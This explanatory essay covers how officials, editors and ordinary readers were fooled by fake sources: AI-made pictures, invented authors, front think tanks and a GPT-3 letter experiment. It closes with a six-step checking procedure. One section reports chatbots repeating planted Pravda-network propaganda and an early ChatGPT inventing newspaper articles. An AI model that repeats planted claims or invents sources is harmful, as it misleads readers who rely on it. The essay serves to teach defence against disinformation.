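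Some of the fakes had visible faults. In a street scene that supposedly showed a missile strike in Tehran, the writing on a wall was not in any language. In another picture, a gunman's shoes didn't match. The editors trusted the agencies, and German law encourages them to do so. Under the "agency privilege", a publisher can generally rely on material from a recognised news agency without verifying it again. Deutsche Welle received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in early 2026. Looking at each for five seconds would take about 24 people a full working day.

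The newest pictures took weeks to correct, and some others took much longer. One, supposedly of a November 2022 protest, has deformed hands and a distorted face, which are typical of AI pictures from that time. It may have been in agency databases for more than three years. After the discovery, many agencies blocked SalamPix or told their clients to stop using its pictures. Baig and Kietzmann don't establish who at SalamPix or among its suppliers made the fakes, or why.

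The editors who published articles by the seven invented Iranian authors also relied on someone else's judgement, as did the Polish politician who reacted to the Peruvian school hoax. These are the six cases told here:

| False source | What people relied on | Time to correction | Consequence | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD News story, 2016 | An alarming headline | One day after the minister's tweet | A public nuclear warning | None |
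| Walter Bloomberg post, April 2025 | A record of accurate headlines | About 20 minutes at CNBC | Shares gained and lost about $2.4 trillion | None known |
| Telegraph front page, May 2025 | The masthead | About five days after the picture appeared | A false boast in the Senate | Possibly made the picture |
| Coup video, December 2025 | The look of a news broadcast | About five days, when the leader asked Macron | A worried private message | Made the video |
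| SalamPix pictures, found in March 2026 | Well-known photo agencies | Weeks, and perhaps years | Fake pictures in major media | Made or altered some pictures |
| Vahidi quotation, August 2026 | Repetition by better-known sources | Hours for Ynet, days for Waltz | A false claim in a prime minister's speech | Made the mushroom cloud |

A text detector would not have helped in any of the six cases. AI was essential only to the coup video and some of the SalamPix pictures, where it produced images rather than prose. A human must have written the 2016 story, and the other written claims were only a sentence or a headline long.

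### Tests of legislators and other professionals

Officials also have to judge messages from people who say they are voters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for public comments on its internet rules and got 21.7 million. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38%. One student submitted seven million with an automated script. The repetition made the fakes easy to spot, but a language model can word every comment differently.

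Kreps and Kriner tested this in 2020. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six subjects, such as gun control and taxes, then trained GPT-3 on the letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters, and counted the replies. The AI letters got replies at a rate only two percentage points lower:

| Subject of the letter | Reply rate for AI letters compared with human ones |
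|---|---|
| Gun control, health | Virtually identical |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about 4 points |

With roughly 16,000 emails of each kind, the margin of error on the overall gap in reply rates is at most about 1.1 percentage points if the replies were independent. So the two-point gap is probably real, which would mean that some offices reacted to something in the AI-written emails. Most offices that would have answered a person's email also answered an AI-written one.

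However, a reply is only a rough sign that the reader believed the letter was real. One AI letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who said she was a single father. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes an answer that began "Hello Rebecca, I am confused". That counted as a reply, although its writer had noticed the mismatch. Aides probably wrote many of the other replies, and an aide may answer a suspicious letter because ignoring a real voter would be worse.

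Students had written the human letters to order, on both sides of each subject, so those weren't from concerned voters either. The experiment therefore measured whether AI wording put offices off, not whether they could recognise an organised campaign, which would have meant rejecting both kinds of letter. Kreps and Kriner suggest looking for details about the legislator's district, which many of the AI letters lacked, but a current model could easily add them.

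Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to make people much better at recognising AI text about it. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts but mistook 36% of the human ones for AI. Their verdict of "AI" therefore had a cue validity of 57 ÷ 36, or about 1.6, hardly better than an inexperienced reader's suspicion of a press article. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions from experts' answers. Eight spine surgeons and trainees couldn't tell who had written applications for training posts, though that is a very small sample.

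These professionals don't work in foreign policy, so the results apply to diplomats and war correspondents only by inference. An analyst who has covered one militia for ten years might recognise a false detail about it at once, but that wouldn't tell her who wrote the piece.

### Why powerful readers may do worse, or better

Claims lose their warning signs as people pass them on. The first followers of the Indian account could see the spelling mistakes and the cartoon. Whoever put the quotation into Netanyahu's speech may have seen only an error-free sentence and the name of a television station. His spokesman didn't explain to the New York Times how the quotation got there. Senior officials get much of their information through aides, so they may know less about where a claim came from than someone who saw the original post.

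Institutions make the problem worse by trusting one another. Reuters relied on CNBC, and Der Spiegel relied on agencies that relied on Abaca Press, much as the Florida newspaper relied on its supplier for the Hoskins column. CNBC's anchor said on air that the report still needed a source, and its reporters repeatedly said that the White House had not confirmed it, but one colleague's misunderstanding undid that caution.

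Officials may also check a claim less carefully when it supports what they have been saying. Scott wrote that Iran was "proving what we've always known", and Dar was quoting praise for his own country's pilots. The public does something similar when it judges headlines by how plausible they sound. But it is hard to tell whether a politician believes a claim or just finds it convenient, because a senator may repeat a useful quotation without thinking much about whether it is real.

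Officials, however, can check things that nobody else can. Netanyahu could have asked Israel's intelligence services, which presumably follow Vahidi's speeches closely. Dar could have had his embassy in London buy a copy of the Telegraph. The unnamed African leader could write to Macron directly, and would have had his answer just as fast by phoning the French embassy. These checks require no skill at judging prose or web addresses, but someone has to decide that a claim needs checking, and people are less likely to do that when the claim sounds right.

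### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Six failures don't show what share of false reports fool officials, editors and traders, who may have received 60 such reports or 60,000. Newspapers don't report the cases in which a desk officer phones an embassy, learns that a story is false and leaves it out of the minister's briefing. A collection of famous mistakes therefore makes officials look more gullible than they are.

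The count may also leave out the more serious mistakes. Asif's tweet and Netanyahu's speech became known because they were public. If a ministry changed a confidential assessment after reading a front institute's report, outsiders might never learn of the mistake, and the ministry might not know of it either. The count omits both successes and failures, and nobody can say which it omits more often.

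The experiment with legislators avoids this problem because Kreps and Kriner knew about every email they sent, including those that got no reply. A ministry or newsroom could get a similar figure by logging each unfamiliar report on arrival, recording what staff decided to do, and checking months later which reports were false.

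## A checking procedure for a crisis

Most readers can't ask an ambassador to make a phone call, as a minister can, and have only a browser and a few minutes. The six checks below take about 20 minutes in total, far longer than people spend on an ordinary article. *Lateral reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) cites Microsoft research in which people spent no more than 70 seconds on 80% of the web pages they visited. The full procedure therefore makes sense only for a piece the reader wants to share or act on.

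### Six checks and when to stop

Each check has a possible result bad enough that the reader can stop there and not rely on the piece. The times are rough estimates for someone using a laptop.

1. Find the piece on the outlet's own site (one minute). Open the site from a bookmark or type its address, without using the link, and search for the headline. Stop if the outlet has nothing on a story that it would surely have kept online. An unfamiliar publisher has no original to compare, so go to the second check.
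2. Look up what others say about the publisher (three or four minutes). Search for its name in quotation marks, together with a word such as "funding". Stop if someone who has investigated the publisher describes it as a front or a copy. If nobody has written about it, the question is still open.
3. Confirm the author, or two or three of the listed experts, through their employer (three minutes online, perhaps a day by email). Find the employer's page with a search, because the links in a biography may be false too. Stop if the employer lists the person in an unrelated field or the person denies the connection. For freelancers, Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, keeps a running list of confirmed fake authors.
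4. Look for earlier copies of the text (two minutes). Paste a distinctive sentence from the middle into a search engine, in quotation marks, and repeat this with two more. Stop if an older version has a different author. A credited reprint under the same name is normal.
5. Check the site's age and funding (four minutes). Look at the registration record, old copies in the Wayback Machine and the small print at the foot of the page. Stop if the record contradicts what the publisher says about its history. If the page names a sponsor with a stake in the subject, read it as that sponsor's statement.
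6. Find independent confirmation of the central claim (five minutes to several days). Look for someone who got the information separately. Stop if a person or body in a position to know has shown that the claim is false.

Quick checks usually come first because any one of them can end the search. Suppose one check takes a minute and exposes 30% of fakes, and another takes ten minutes and exposes 60%, independently of the first. On a fake, starting with the quick check takes 8 minutes on average (1 + 0.7 × 10), and starting with the slow one takes 10.4 (10 + 0.4 × 1). The best check to start with is the one with the highest chance of exposing a fake per minute.

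Only the sixth check tests whether the claim is true. A consular officer who needs to know whether an airport is open should start with that check, and may never need to find out who wrote the article.

Teachers often use a shorter procedure called SIFT. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a paper on designing AI assistants that support people's own judgement, lists its steps as stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Adlam's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* gives a checklist for think tanks that also includes reading the method behind any ranking. A serious index should explain its data, weighting and uncertainty. That is a fair test of the Burke Institute's sovereignty index, but applying it takes some expertise, and a chatbot could write a plausible method in seconds.

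### Why fact-checkers leave the page

The second check is a form of lateral reading, which means leaving a page to look up its publisher in other sources. The name comes from the browser tabs that fact-checkers open side by side. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge live websites while thinking aloud.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged minimumwage.com, which a public relations firm for the restaurant industry had set up.

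| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before leaving the College's first page, for those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

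Sixty percent of the students thought the splinter group was the more reliable source. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references at the end of its article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. The Burke Institute's copied papers would have looked trustworthy by that standard, since most were real research.

One fact-checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then read about the group on Wikipedia. When he returned to the page, he recognised the advice that "no group should be singled out" as an argument against protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

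Leaving the page doesn't help much without some skill at searching. One historian typed the name of minimumwage.com as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a full page of results from the group she was trying to investigate. She gave up and went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers also looked through the results before choosing one, a habit that researchers call click restraint. One skipped the first four results and opened the fifth, which described the site's parent institute as a front group.

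The groups were small, and the fact-checkers came from well-regarded organisations. Both publishers had also been in the news for years, so a competent search was bound to find something about them. But a reader who looked up the Burke Institute in July 2026 would probably have found little besides its own site and posts, because nobody had yet exposed it.

### Whether lessons work

Students can learn to read laterally. In a trial described by Edutopia, half of the students had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, while the other half had their usual government classes. On a later test of judging sites and claims, scores rose by 71% in the first group and 25% in the second. If both groups started at the same level, the trained students finished about 37% ahead (171 ÷ 125). That is a large gain for five hours of teaching, although Edutopia's phrase "nearly doubled" is generous. The students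 knew they were taking a test, so the trial doesn't show how often they check a link at home.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites a review by Kozyreva and colleagues that draws on 81 studies of ways to help people resist misinformation. The review covers many methods, so not all 81 studies are evidence for lateral reading.

### How a search can raise belief in a false story

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe a false article. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular recent articles, sometimes after being told to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first four experiments, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article by 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points. In the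 fifth, where the researchers could check that people had searched, the share rose by 10.7 points.

In the second experiment, the same people judged a false article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Waiting didn't solve the problem, because searching still raised belief in false articles by 6.6 points three to six months after publication.

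The likely cause is a data void, a subject on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Low-quality sites copy one another, most false stories are never fact-checked, and the fact-checks that do appear often take days or weeks. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google had shown people. Belief in false stories rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from sites that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, but not among those who saw only highly rated sites. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

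The wording of a search mattered a great deal. About 9% of searches consisted of the false article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" alone did. In the sixth check, the reader should therefore describe the event in her own words. Searching for "harbour closed" and the port's name will find better sources than searching for a headline about a "secret minefield plot".

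Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment, compared with 5.7 for false ones. It therefore made people more likely to believe what they read, but hardly better at telling true from false. This doesn't contradict the results for fact-checkers, who knew how to search and were looking up a publisher. Aslett and colleagues tested ordinary users trying to check a story.

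*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. After searching, 104 people lowered their average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9. Their ratings were low to begin with, so they may have searched for reasons to reject the videos. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment was also about COVID-19.

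### Signed content credentials

Publishers can also attach proof of origin to a file with a content credential, a signed record that follows the C2PA standard. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a coalition to develop the standard. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma in the file. It puts the hash into a record and signs the record with a secret key. The record can also list the date, the tools used and later edits. The reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature against the publisher's public certificate. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since the holder of the secret key signed it.

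A valid credential thus identifies the signer and shows that the file is intact, but it doesn't show that the content is true or the signer honest. The people who copied Der Spiegel could not have signed as Der Spiegel without stealing its key. But the Burke Institute could have signed a copied paper in its own name, and the Port St. Joe Star could in good faith have signed the column by the invented Ervin B. Hoskins.

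Newsrooms and camera makers have mostly used credentials for photographs and video. The standard also allows a record to be embedded in plain text as invisible characters, but a website that cleans up pasted text can delete them, and a screenshot does not preserve them. Readers in 2026 are unlikely to find a credential on an op-ed, and a missing one is not evidence that the op-ed is fake.

### AI assistants as source checkers

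A reader in a hurry may paste a link into ChatGPT or Claude and ask whether to trust it. An assistant with web access can do parts of several checks within a minute, such as looking for older copies and visiting the experts' university pages. But it searches the same web as the reader, so a data void can mislead it too. Some publishers also write for chatbots, as the Hanover Institute apparently did.

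Estimates of how often this works differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian propaganda in bulk, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots, which repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

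NewsGuard blames planting, in which the network publishes so much that chatbots pick up its content. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, because the chatbots referred to these sites mainly on narrow questions that better outlets had not covered. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts were worded as if the claim were true or asked for an article based on it. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

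Researchers could settle the dispute by tracking a planted claim over time. Once reliable outlets have covered it, chatbots should mostly stop repeating the claim if the cause is a lack of good sources, but continue if the cause is volume. In the first hours of a war, the reader faces the same risk either way, since the planted article may be the only one on the subject.

Those tests used 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. The kinds of mistakes models make have also changed. Futurism describes an early version of ChatGPT that made up entire Guardian articles, with bylines. An assistant that can open web pages has less need to guess, but the reader should still open the links it gives. Asking "Who runs this institute, and where does it say so?" is safer than asking "Is this reliable?", because she can check the first answer herself.

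### The checks on three known fakes

The table applies the six checks and the two shortcuts (style and address) to a fake Der Spiegel page from the Doppelganger campaign, a Burke Institute article and the Hoskins column. The results are for a reader who found each one when it was new, before anybody had exposed it.

| Check | Copied Der Spiegel page | Burke Institute article | Hoskins column |
|---|---|---|---|
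| Writing style | Weak clue, since the German was often poor | Weak clue in a few machine-translated articles | No, it could show only that AI had helped |
| Web address | Yes, if she knows spiegel.de | No, the address matches the name | No, it is the newspaper's real address |
| 1. Outlet's own site | Yes, the story isn't there | No original to compare | No, the column is there |
| 2. What others say about the publisher | No, a search for the name finds the real magazine | Little to find before August 2026 | No, the newspaper is genuine |
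| 3. Author or experts | Yes, if it borrows a real journalist's name | Yes, several had never heard of the institute | Perhaps, but a freelancer has no employer to ask |
| 4. Earlier copies | No, the false story was new | Yes, for 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled | No, other copies carry the same name |
| 5. Site age and funding | Yes, the address dates from 2022 and the magazine from 1947 | Warning only, with a 2025 address and no named founder | No, the newspaper's record is genuine |
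| 6. Central claim | Yes, if it reports an invented event | No, the copied research may be sound | No, the argument may be fair |

Lateral reading works worst on the copied page, where it can mislead. A reader who searches for "Der Spiegel" will learn that it is a famous magazine and may trust the copy more. To avoid this, she has to do the first check before the second, or search for the domain name instead of the magazine's.

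The Hoskins column passes almost every check. Mina reports that location details on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran, although his biography called him an American, and that Meta had removed his Instagram account in August, the month before the column appeared in Florida. A few minutes on his profiles might therefore have raised suspicion. But that clue was partly luck, since the operators used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, according to Iran Journal, and a more careful group might have left no trace of Iran. Many honest people also use VPNs or write from abroad, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the author about it before concluding anything.

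PeaceVoice, the supplier the newspaper had trusted, was better placed than any reader to find out who Hoskins was. It could, for example, have asked for an editor who had met him. After the exposure, it tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The new rules may not stop an impostor who writes his own prose, and they could keep out the retired officer in Lisbon, who is honest about who she is.

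No check in the table would have revealed who paid for the Hoskins column, and OpenAI couldn't establish it either. The Nairobi freelancer's op-ed against the port deal would pass every check. Exposing the government behind it would probably take a leak, a legal filing or an admission by the consultancy.

### When no check finishes in time

If the reader has to decide before the checks are finished, the safest default is not to share the piece. Her post would look like one more confirmation to the next person who checks it.

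Someone who holds off sharing a report can still take precautions. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording that the Dark Clark operators released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Someone in La Paz who heard the recording before the denial could sensibly have filled a few buckets, which does almost no harm if the story is false. Forwarding the recording to 200 neighbours might have started a panic. Similarly, a consular officer who can't wait for confirmation could, for example, tell citizens to pack and keep their phones on before telling them to leave.

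Anyone who has to mention the piece should attribute the claim to the page, not the institution it names. If the page is a copy, writing "Der Spiegel reports that gas will run out" lends the magazine's reputation to whoever made it. "A page at spiegel.ltd, which looks like Der Spiegel, says that gas will run out" is accurate even if the page is fake, and gives readers the address to check.

Stating a probability also helps, because "reportedly" could mean anything from even odds to near certainty. Suppose the fictional Institute for Strait Security reports that a navy has mined a harbour, and in the reader's experience about 30% of such early reports turn out to be true. She can tell her colleagues that the report has about a 30% chance of being true, that it comes from one site she doesn't know, and when she will check again.

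The best time to look again depends on how soon a true report would be confirmed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that shipping companies or other outlets would confirm a real minefield within six hours, and a 5% chance that someone would seem to confirm a false one. If nobody has done so after six hours, the odds fall from 30:70 to (30 × 0.20):(70 × 0.95), a probability of about 8%. After only one hour, when the chances of confirmation might be 10% and 1%, the lack of confirmation would lower the probability only from 30% to 28%. She would learn very little by checking every ten minutes, so she should set an alarm for six hours' time. If she has already passed the report on, she should send whatever she learns to the same people.
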